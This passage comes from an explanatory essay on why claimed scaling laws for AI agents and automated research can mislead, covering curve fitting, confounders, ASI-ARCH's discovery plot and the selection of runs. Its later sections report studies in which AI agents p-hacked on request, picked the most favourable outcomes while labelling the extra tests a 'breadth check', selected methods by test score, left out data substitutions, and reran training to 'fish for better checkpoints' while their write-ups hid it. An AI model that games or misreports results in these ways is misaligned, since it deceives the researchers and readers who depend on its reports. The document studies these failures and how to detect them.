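The US patent data resemble the x − 5 curve. A power law with an exponent of 1.35 and a straight line starting from a threshold of roughly 10,500 inhabitants fit them equally well, each with an R² of 0.85. Barthelemy judged that the local exponents favoured super-linear growth, but the benchmark method gave an exponent of 1.19 ± 0.24, a range that includes linear growth.

### Judging a trend by eye

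Researchers often judge whether a trend is clean by looking at a plot. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) judged trends this way for 46 tests of language models, on subjects such as reading comprehension and arithmetic. Each plot compared performance on one test with the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. They looked for any relation that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation, a broader category than power laws.

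They classed 18 of the 46 plots, or 39%, as predictable. Of the others, nine had no trend, seven were noisy, six changed direction, four got worse as the loss improved, and two showed a sudden breakthrough. They also found that a narrow range of losses can hide a trend as well as make one look better than it is. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one research group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Another group's results covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend.

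Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical cut-off for "predictable", which prompted a reanalysis by Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*. Robertson asked GPT-o3, an OpenAI model, to label the same plots. With a strict prompt, the model called 3 of them predictable. A prompt closer to the original definition gave 24 in one run and 30 in another, and a further prompt gave 23. (Robertson's text at one point gives the top of the range as 27, but the published labels add up to 30.)

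In every run, GPT-o3 classified the 13 trendless and inverse plots as not predictable, as Lourie and colleagues had. Its classifications differed from theirs on plots with some improvement and some noise or bending, where a verdict on a claimed scaling law is most likely to be needed. On those plots, the model's answer depended on the wording of the prompt and, to a lesser extent, on chance. A research agent that relies on a model to classify plots by eye has the same problem.

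The experiment cannot show which labels were right, because nobody knows the correct answers. Despite its title, it doesn't measure how much people disagree, since it includes only one human classification. Part of the spread from 3 to 30 comes from prompts that set different standards rather than from misread plots. The grouping of the plots may also have influenced GPT-o3's labels, because Robertson took them from figures in which Lourie and colleagues had already sorted the plots by category. The results come from a single model, and newer models have since surpassed it.

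Robertson recommends explicit numerical rules, such as an R² of at least 0.9 for a stated curve. Such a rule would make the labels reproducible but wouldn't ensure they were correct, since all four noiseless curves in the table above would qualify as power laws.

### Power laws as summaries

A defender of the invented paper could reply that no real system follows a power law exactly, and a simple formula can be useful without being the true one. Physicists have had this argument about fractals, shapes whose measured properties follow a power law in the measurement's resolution. For *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues surveyed 96 reports of fractals in physics journals from 1990 to 1996. The power laws typically covered about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20, although a mathematical fractal requires infinitely many orders of magnitude.

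Avnir and colleagues nevertheless defended fitting these power laws. Such a fit describes a complicated shape concisely and lets researchers relate its structure to its behaviour. Often the only alternative is to throw the data away. But they questioned the step from a good fit to the claim that nature is fractal. *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions* shows that this step is risky, because simple random arrangements produce apparent fractals over one to two orders of magnitude.

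The defence works for a modest claim. "Between 10 and 80 agents, doubling the team multiplied output by about 2.2" is a fair summary of the invented runs if the paper also reports the uncertainty. The rival curve, 1.29·(x − 2.5), gives factors between 2.1 and 2.3 for the same doublings, so it hardly matters which one a reader uses. In another post, *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (2007), Shalizi advises researchers to ask whether they really care about the exact form. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers, who may only need to know that very large files are fairly common.

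The form does matter when someone wants to explain the pattern, predict sizes outside the tested range or make certain decisions within it. Suppose a company has two teams of 40 agents and is thinking of merging them. Under the power law, the merger would raise output by about 9%, as would merging two teams of 400. Under the rival curve, a merger saves one team's overhead, which would raise output by about 3% for teams of 40 and 0.3% for teams of 400.

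## Trends produced by the design of the study

Even a precise exponent on the right curve reflects every difference between the small and large teams, and the number of agents may be only one of them. Anything else that varies with team size and could produce the trend is a confounder.

### What else grows with the team

Say that the simulation gives each agent 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The team of 10 can then spend 1 million tokens and the team of 80 can spend 8 million. If output depends on both the number of agents N and the total tokens T, a simple model is

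y = A · N^a · T^b

Since T is always 100,000 × N, the fitted exponent is a + b, and the four runs give an estimate of that sum but not of a or b separately. If b is 1, then a is 0.12, and a team eight times larger with the same total tokens would complete 28% more tasks. If b is 1.2, then a is −0.08, and the larger team would complete 15% fewer. Running more seeds would not separate a from b, because tokens and agents rise in exact proportion in every run.

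Other confounders, such as a longer list of tasks or more running time for the larger teams, also add to the total. As Zarov and colleagues trained their organisations of AI agents, they raised the time limit from two hours to about five, and the average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. They point out that every total per run grows with the length of the run, even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change. They therefore plotted communication per hour, but noted that this also rises when an organisation keeps more agents busy at once.

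Increasing the population can also change how often the same agents meet. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that scaling up "is not a neutral change", because in a large population the same pair may never meet again. If agents pair up at random for 90 rounds, each meets every other about ten times in a team of 10 and about once in a team of 80. Cooperation that relies on remembering who helped last time could therefore collapse as the team grows, even if all other settings stay the same.

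The number of agents on the horizontal axis can also be misleading. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), an increase from 8 to 64 agents raised token use by only 11.8%, and quality stayed the same. In a separate series with self-organising agents, about 45% of a group of 256 were idle, so a curve plotted against the nominal group size would count idle agents as active.

### Holding the budget fixed

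If every team gets 1 million tokens in total, b drops out of the fitted exponent, but the question changes. A fixed allowance per agent measures how output grows as both agents and total tokens increase, whereas a fixed total measures whether the same budget produces more output when more agents share it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) poses the second question as a choice between making one agent stronger and running many in parallel. A paper can reasonably ask either question if its abstract makes clear which one it answers. Neither design holds everything constant, since even under the fixed total, each agent's share falls from 100,000 tokens to 12,500 as the team grows.

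Much of a team's apparent advantage over a single agent can disappear when both write the same number of tokens. On a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, Zarov and colleagues' single agent scored 23.8% and an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 39.0%. A single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation scored 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks on which the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, the extra tokens alone recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation also had a real but separate advantage in speed, finishing about three times sooner by an estimate that left out delays from a busy server.

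The answer can also depend on the size of the fixed budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the two at equal budgets of "thinking tokens", the text that a model writes for itself before answering. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of multi-step questions, agents working in sequence got 46% right at a budget of 100 tokens, against 33% for a single agent. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 55% right, against 51% for the agents working in sequence.

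Equal budgets are hard to enforce. The budgets in that comparison were only requested, and at the highest setting the multi-agent system wrote about twice as many visible words as the single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier study that matched the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of iterations, but the single agent still took 7.2 turns and the centrally managed team took 27.7. Counting every token isn't clearly fairer. The single agent in a pilot read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly penalise a team for reading the same prompts several times.

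### The ASI-ARCH scaling law

A claimed scaling law can also measure size by computing time. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system that designs and tests neural networks without human help. They first posted the paper in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and announced "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself" in the abstract. Their evidence was a plot in which cumulative discoveries rose almost linearly with hours of computing. The main text gave no equation, exponent or confidence interval.

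ASI-ARCH searched for better forms of linear attention, a component of language models whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length. One module proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained the network, and a third analysed the results to guide later proposals. The system ran 1,773 experiments on small networks with 20 million parameters. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, an existing human design, and passed the first filter. The developers retrained some of these designs at 340 million parameters. Of those retrained, 106 achieved state-of-the-art results at that size according to the first version of the paper, and 105 according to the revised one.

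According to a disclosure in the revised version, people wrote the manuscript and used language models only for formatting. People therefore made the overclaim about experiments that an AI system ran.

All the points on the plot come from a single search. The points further left show that search at earlier moments, so they are not independent observations of what a search with less compute would find. To measure how discoveries scale with compute, researchers would have to run separate searches with different compute budgets.

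A constant success rate is enough to produce the straight line. If a fixed share p of experiments succeeds, n experiments produce about p × n successes, which is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1 for any p. In the revised figures, p is 105/1,773, or about one in 17. A program that learned nothing and drew designs at random from a fixed pool would produce the same line if one design in 17 was good enough.

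### Why running totals look so regular

Suppose a search has ten equal stages, which yield 14, 7, 12, 9, 13, 6, 11, 15, 8 and 10 discoveries, or 105 in all. A straight line through those ten numbers has an R² of 0.01, because the yield varies without a trend. A straight line through the running total (14, 21, 33 and so on up to 105) has an R² of 0.997. Each total includes all the earlier discoveries, so the running total can never fall, and a poor stage barely shows in it.

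The running total can also hide a real decline in the success rate. The table shows this for a rate that falls steadily from the first experiment to the last, with no chance variation.

| Success rate over the search | R² of a line through the running total |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.000 |
| Falls by half | 0.993 |
| Falls by 80% | 0.971 |
| Falls to zero | 0.938 |

A search whose discovery rate had fallen to zero by its last experiment would still have an R² of 0.94. A constant rate wouldn't reach 1.000 in practice, because with 105 discoveries chance alone would typically lower R² to about 0.992. That is slightly lower than the R² for a rate that falls by half, so R² can't be used to distinguish a constant rate from one that halves.

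Counting discoveries in the first and second halves of the search is a better check, but 105 discoveries are too few to make it reliable. If the rate fell gradually by half over the whole search, the expected split would be about 61 to 44. A test at the 5% level would detect a difference of that size only about 40% of the time.

### Which designs counted

The height of the ASI-ARCH line also depended on how many designs the developers chose to retrain. According to the revised paper, they selected about 150 of the 1,350 that had passed the first filter. The overall success rate is therefore a product of three shares:

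(1,350/1,773) × (150/1,350) × (105/150) = 0.76 × 0.11 × 0.70 = 0.059

The developers chose the middle share by retraining 150 of the 1,350. If those 150 were typical, retraining all 1,350 would have yielded about 945 "discoveries" from the same search. The first version gave the number retrained as about 400, which would lower the last share from 70% to about 26% and the hypothetical total to roughly 360.

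The shape of the line also depends on this choice. Taking an equal number of designs from each stage of the search would help keep the line straight. Favouring high-scoring designs would probably favour later ones, because average scores in the system's pool of leading candidates kept rising. This could hide a falling success rate. The revised paper does not explain how the developers chose the 150 designs, so readers can't tell which method they used.

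The standard for a discovery stayed fixed as well. All 105 designs had a lower loss and a higher average test score than Gated DeltaNet, another human design, but none had to beat the designs that ASI-ARCH had already found. After the first 200 experiments, the system updated its pool of the 50 best designs at regular intervals. At each step, it modified one of the top ten and took ideas from four others. Among the counted designs that appeared after about the 900th experiment, roughly 78% had a parent design from before that point. A slightly modified version of a design that beats Gated DeltaNet will often beat it too, and some of the 105 share a name and are similar. A steady count of discoveries could therefore come from real progress or from variations on early successes.

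Counting only new records would give a very different curve. If 105 designs of varying quality arrive in random order, the expected number that beat every earlier design is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/105, or about 5. That sum grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of designs, so the curve for a search that wasn't improving would flatten quickly.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used a standard of this kind in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Their 16 AI researchers, all instances of the same language model, ran 80 rounds of proposals in the same field as ASI-ARCH. A researcher earned credit only for how much its design improved on the best one available when the round began, so repeating an earlier success earned nothing.

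Liu and colleagues also controlled for computation, which ASI-ARCH did only loosely. They trained designs that use more computation per token on fewer tokens, so that every network used the same total amount, and required each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. ASI-ARCH trained all its candidates on the same number of tokens and stopped a run for slowness only if it took more than twice as long as the baseline. Its five finalists, at 1.3 billion parameters, trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware. Some of their advantage may therefore come from doing more computation per token.

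### What ASI-ARCH did find

The critics of the law mostly accepted that ASI-ARCH worked. A post on the forum LessWrong, *asi arch does this hold up*, calls the engineering real and the system useful but denies that it revealed a universal law of discovery. (LessWrong flagged the post as AI-assisted writing of insufficient quality, though that doesn't affect this point.)

The developers' best defence is that a steady success rate was not inevitable. Easy improvements could have run out after a few hundred experiments, which would have flattened the plot. The plot did not visibly flatten, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for another thousand experiments. The designs also held up reasonably well in larger networks. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on the average of 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by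 0.34. Three other finalists also beat Mamba2, and the fifth beat DeltaNet by only 0.07.

These results would support a claim such as "over 1,773 experiments, designs that beat the baseline kept appearing at a roughly constant rate", but not a law of scientific discovery, which would have to cover other searches, budgets and fields.

The revised paper comes closer to that modest sentence. Xu and colleagues removed the reference to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, from the title, and the claim of a law from the abstract. But they kept the near-linear plot, now with the number of experiments on the horizontal axis. They still conclude from it that more computing "translates reliably into more discoveries", and see no sign of saturation.

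They also reran the search twice with a different language model, to check that its progress was not specific to one run. Each rerun produced 120 results, about 7% of the original number. The final best scores differed by 3.4%, and the areas under the two curves of best score so far differed by 0.45%.

The reruns are good evidence that the system can reach similar scores again, but they don't test the law, because Xu and colleagues compared the best score so far, not the number of discoveries. A best score so far can never fall. In one rerun it was 2.35 after 20 results, still 2.35 after 100, and 2.52 by the end. Two curves with long flat stretches at about the same height will have nearly equal areas under them, whether or not discoveries arrive at a constant rate.

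### What independent agents would do anyway

A linear trend isn't much of a discovery if a system with no interesting properties would produce it. If 80 agents work on separate tasks, never communicate, and each complete one task a day on average, together they complete an average of 80 a day. Output grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the exponent is 1. A near-linear result is informative only if there was a reason to expect something worse, such as crowding or a shortage of tasks, and the author measured how much worse it could have been.

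The expected baseline depends on the measure. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for 10 agents and 98% for 80. This growth cannot stay near-linear, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the measure is the number of pairs of agents that could exchange messages, the baseline is N(N − 1)/2, which rises from 45 for 10 agents to 3,160 for 80, with an apparent exponent of 2.04. An AI system that had only counted these pairs could report the result as strongly super-linear communication.

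Linear growth in the number of agents that contribute independent evidence would be surprising, because any constant correlation between agents limits that number. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proves that linear growth requires the correlation to fall at least as fast as 1/N.

The most direct way to establish the baseline is to run the agents separately. Zarov and colleagues had eight agents attempt each task on their own, then had another copy of the model choose one of the eight answers. Their organisation of up to eight specialists did better than this baseline on eight of 14 benchmarks and worse on five, with an average lead of less than one point. Communication helped most with work that agents had to divide or combine. The invented paper has no such comparison, so its claim of super-linear scaling depends on an assumption about what 80 separate agents would have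 done.

Novelty is a separate problem, because ASI-ARCH compared each proposal only with the five most similar ones in its own history. A language model judged whether the new one was different enough, which kept the system from repeating itself but did not check whether the idea already existed in other people's work. A language model also classified the origin of each design component, tracing 51.7% to the research literature that the developers had supplied and classifying 10.1% as original. Among the 105 counted designs, the original share was 6.6%. Xu and colleagues regard this reliance on proven ideas as a strength, and it may well be one for building better networks.

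### Scaling exponents in Avalon-M1

Nobody seems to have documented an overclaimed law from a simulation of language-model agents as fully as critics have examined ASI-ARCH. The closest case in method is Avalon-M1, a system that Zarov and colleagues trained, but they reported their results carefully. They fitted power laws to organisations with one to eight specialists. Lines of code grew with an exponent of 0.41, the number of pairs exchanging private messages with 1.02, and reads of the shared archive with 1.13.

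Part of the steeply diminishing returns suggested by the exponent of 0.41 may come from leaving one agent out of the count. Zarov and colleagues counted only the specialists, not the chief executive, which hires them and can also do some of the work. If output were exactly proportional to the total number of agents, it would be a(N + 1), where N is the number of specialists, and a power law fitted against N would have an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge this, call the fits descriptive, and add that such an analysis would normally need sizes spanning orders of magnitude.

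The exponent for code also depended on the type of task. It was 0.66 where many strategies could work and 0.31 where the agents had to meet a fixed specification, so an average over both depends on how many of each the author includes. The chief executive also decided how many specialists to hire, up to a limit, and may have hired more for bigger jobs. Zarov and colleagues compared organisations within the same environment, which removes differences between environments but not between easier and harder tasks inside one. Assigning team sizes at random would remove both kinds of difference.

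## Selecting among runs, metrics and fits

A study free of confounders can still mislead if a research agent ran it ten times and reported only the steepest line. Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values are calculated as if the author would have reported the same analysis whatever the result. When the author chooses the analysis because of its result, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can produce false positives far more often.

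### The best of many tries

A test at the 5% level finds an effect that isn't there one time in twenty. If an author runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one such false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asking it for interesting patterns. The agent checked every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, which was that more educated people had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Eleven unrelated variables would be enough to produce a result like that, because they form 55 pairs and the smallest of 55 independent p-values averages 1/56, or 0.018.

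Reporting only the highest of several estimates also inflates the result. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and each experiment estimates it with a standard error of 0.10. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of ten independent estimates averages about 1.15. The invented paper's exponent of 1.12 is roughly the average for the highest of five or six. One experiment has a 2.5% chance of producing a 95% interval entirely above 1, while ten have a 22% chance of producing at least one such interval.

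Tries that share data or seeds tend to err in the same direction, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. The table assumes that every pair of tries has the same correlation.

| Correlation between tries | At least one false positive in 20 tests | Average of the highest of ten exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.00 |

Robustness checks are also less reassuring when their results are correlated. By the formula given earlier for correlated agents, ten refits with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. If all ten give an exponent above 1, the other nine add very little evidence to the first.

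### Choices in a scaling study

An agent analysing the invented simulation could choose among, say, five measures of output, four ranges of team sizes and three fitting methods. Combining these choices gives 60 possible exponents from the same runs.

Many of the exponents would be close together. Dropping the 20-agent or the 40-agent run as an outlier raises the exponent from 1.12 to 1.15, and dropping the run at either end lowers it to 1.05. New seeds can change the exponent more, especially if the agent reruns some sizes more than others. Suppose it runs the 80-agent simulation five times, keeps the highest result and runs every other size once. With the scatter of the invented data, this adds about 0.08 to the exponent on average. An agent could do this without intending to deceive, by suspecting a bug whenever the result for the largest team is lower than expected and rerunning only that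 size.

Keeping the best of five runs at every size would distort the exponent less. If the relative noise is the same at every size, this raises the whole curve without changing its slope. If small teams vary more, it inflates their results most and makes the slope too shallow.

### The cost of another try

Software can now run thousands of analyses in seconds. *p-hacking-skills* is a tool for studying p-hacking, which means searching through analyses for a small p-value and reporting it as if it came from a single planned test. Its developers created a dataset in which the true effect was zero and listed 25,920 analyses of it that a referee might accept. Six parallel processes ran all of them in about 12 seconds, and the smallest p-value was 0.001.

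The developers then repeated the search on 200 datasets that also had no effect. In 64% of them, it found a p-value at least as small. The analyses overlapped heavily, since the smallest p-value from 25,920 independent tests would have averaged about 0.00004. I estimate from these figures that the search was still equivalent to roughly a thousand independent tests.

A shorter search, limited to 60 tries, typically took about a second or less. On data with no effect, it found p < 0.05 97% of the time for a design that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, which offered 20,736 analyses, and 33% of the time for a design that offered only 672.

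Simulation runs take longer than refits, but searching over them is still practical. Fujimura's limits allowed two 30-minute experiments at a time, so ten extra experiments would take two and a half hours.

### Whether agents search for significance

The documentation for *p-hacking-skills* summarises an experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), who ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when asked to give an "upper-bound" estimate by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result. They wrote loops over the possible analyses and ranked the results by significance.

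Newer agents select favourable results under a much milder prompt. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agent to explain its choice. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

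Testing each of the 18 outcome measurements once and reporting the best would give a significant result at most about 60% of the time. That could explain Opus's rate. The two agents with higher rates must also have varied something else, such as the subgroup or the control variables.

Random assignment did not prevent the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna data from three published experiments, after shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that no real effect remained. It reported a significant effect in 94% to 100% of the datasets, depending on the study.

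To measure how far the results drive an agent's choice, they reran the agent on random subsamples of its data. They compared how often it chose the same analysis when that analysis looked at least as significant as the original (a₁) with how often it did so otherwise (a₀). If u is the reported p-value, the corrected one is

p = u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

If the results don't affect the choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed observational survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check". The reported p-value was 0.0123. The agent chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, and correcting for this difference raises the p-value to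 0.030. If it had always picked the smallest of six independent p-values, the corrected p-value would have been 0.072.

The correction multiplied the p-value by 2.4 for the survey data, compared with a median of 15 for the three published experiments and 19 for the simulated trials. This doesn't show that agents search less in observational data, because the survey prompt suggested a particular kind of regression, the survey may contain a real effect, and 2.4 comes from one analysis. On observational data about minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification.

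Findings about particular agents also become outdated quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that assigned agents political views on immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to report results that matched its assigned view, as in the original study, but Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not. Yet GPT-6-Luna found significance in 98% of the empty trials, so an agent's resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence that it will resist another.

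Selection can also happen after the analysis is finished. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, describes a study in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported.

### Selection inside automated research systems

Those experiments concern data analysis, but Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that neither system could have seen in training. They tested separately for each of four faults.

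**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard. The names were random codes, but in some runs the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see those scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, though the order of the list changed every time.

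**Using test data in training.** Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which capped honest accuracy at about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory did, but The AI Scientist scored 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs and one other, it had used a subset of the data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed this, and The AI Scientist's papers also sometimes left it out.

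Luo and colleagues let Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist use two equally valid measures of accuracy, and noise in the test data lowered one more than the other. They found no sign that either system chose the more flattering measure. The order of the measures did affect what Agent Laboratory reported. With one ordering it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, and with the other it usually reported both. The AI Scientist often replaced them with measures of its own.

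**Selecting by test score.** A researcher should choose a method using training and validation data, then use the test data once to measure its performance. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed |
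|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same experiments both times. The bias comes partly from the systems' design, because the component that picks the winner has access to the test results. A stronger language model might be less influenced by them, but hiding them would be more reliable. The equivalent fault in a scaling study would be choosing simulations by how straight or steep their lines turned out.

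### What the logs reveal

Readers can rarely spot such selection from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had an automated auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether papers from the two systems contained a particular fault. They used 200 cases per fault, half of them faulty, and planted some faults themselves where the systems rarely produced them.

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The share of papers it caught with selection by test score rose from 32% to 67%.

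Even with the logs, the audit wrongly flagged 30% of the sound cases across the four faults and caught 78% of the faulty ones. If one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers flagged for it would have it. This kind of audit is more useful for deciding which papers a person should check than for rejecting papers automatically. It also cannot use the logs to detect runs that were never recorded.

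### Fishing for better checkpoints

More recent models have selected among runs while recognising that this would inflate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI that Owen (2026) reports in full. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen this method.

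Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline, while Fable's method failed to improve on the baseline. Sol's share was 35% under a more generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably, and the 15% figure accounts for that. Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Both models reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely inflate the scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged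 the earlier work behind them.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates an average more than choosing the single best run does. Suppose an agent tests ten equally good runs on four datasets, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the run with the highest average inflates the average by about 0.8 points. Taking the highest score on each dataset inflates it by about 1.5 points, and quite possibly no single run achieved all four scores.

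InnovationEval shows that an agent can identify a comparison as unfair and still omit the information readers need to correct it. It covers one research problem and a handful of agents, so it can't show how common this behaviour is.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Searching is a normal part of research, and these agents, like anyone else, have to try things to find anything interesting. *p-hacking-skills* does not treat a search as misconduct, and objects only to reporting the result it selects as a single planned test.

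The experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues support this defence. When they gave the simulated programme a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, GPT-6-Luna picked an outcome that the programme affected in 87 of 99 datasets. Its search was therefore good at finding outcomes worth testing. When they ran the agents' chosen analyses on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% came out significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. The analyses themselves were sound, and the false positives came from choosing and testing them on the same data.

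Disclosing a search does not correct for it. Claude Code told Kucharski that it had searched every pair of variables, but it still printed the p-value for a single test. An author can correct for the number of tries, for instance by dividing the 5% threshold by that number. This works only if the number is right. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the agents' own corrections failed because the agents had already used the data to decide which analyses to count.

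The replay method works without a count, but it misses some real effects. It detected the 6.2-point effect in 50% of datasets, while the agents' analyses detected it in 68% of new datasets. It also needs a dataset large enough to subsample, so it can't be used on a study with four runs.

The new data must stay separate from the old. In simulations with no true effect, *p-hacking-skills* continued from a pilot study to a second study only if the pilot's p-value was below 0.10. Reporting the second study alone gave a false positive 5% of the time. Pooling the two raised the rate to 17%, and reporting whichever looked better raised it to 58%.

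An economist with one historical dataset may have no way to get more data, but a researcher running a simulation can generate more by changing the seed. The research agent in the invented paper could therefore easily check its result on new runs. It could explore as many measures and fits as it liked, provided that it chose one measure and one fit before the new runs began and reported the exponent from those runs even if it was 1.02.

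## Using the fitted curve outside the tested range

The research agent in the invented paper could rerun its four team sizes with new seeds, choose its analysis in advance and get 1.12 again without simulating a team larger than 80. But the abstract calls the result a "law", which implies that it also holds for teams of 1,000 and 10,000. Applying a fitted curve outside the measured range is called extrapolation. Errors that hardly matter inside that range can become enormous when the curve is extrapolated.

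### Forecasting one new run

Going from 80 to 10,000 agents makes the team 125 times larger. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.70 to 1.54, so the four runs are compatible with output rising by a factor of anywhere from about 29 (125^0.70) to about 1,700 (125^1.54).

The interval for the exponent only describes the slope of the line. Someone who wants to know how many tasks a particular new run will complete needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the uncertain height of the line and for the scatter of the new run around it. On logarithmic axes, its half-width is

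t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (ln x₀ − m)² / Σ(ln xᵢ − m)²)

where x₀ is the new team size, n is the number of runs and t is the multiplier (4.30 for four runs). As before, s is the typical distance of a run from the line and m is the average of the logarithms of the tested sizes. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new run's own scatter, 1/n for the height of the line, and the last term for its slope. Only the last term depends on the new size, and it grows with the square of the logarithmic distance from the data.

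| New team size | Predicted tasks | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 17 to 71 |
| 160 | 224 | 80 to 630 |
| 1,280 | 2,300 | 400 to 13,400 |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | 1,800 to 300,000 |

More runs would shrink the terms for height and slope, but not the 1, which represents the scatter of individual runs around the curve. Even after thousands of runs had shrunk the exponent's interval almost to zero, the range containing 95% of new runs would still extend a factor of about 1.34 above and below the curve. Presenting a narrow interval for the exponent as the accuracy of a forecast leaves out this scatter.

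The prediction interval also assumes that the power law continues. The rival curve from earlier, 1.29·(x − 2.5), predicts about 12,900 tasks for 10,000 agents, which is inside the interval. If the simulation's pool held only 1,500 tasks, however, output could never exceed 1,500, and the interval would not contain the true value. Any ceiling of the kind in Amdahl's law would have the same effect.

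### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

The same problems appear in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026), which used 89 data points from real language models rather than four from simulations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have, so the paper proposed estimating the numbers by testing how many obscure facts each model knows. Nobody can work out the founding year of a small university from other facts, so a model that knows it must have stored it. Earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the amount a model knows implies a minimum size.

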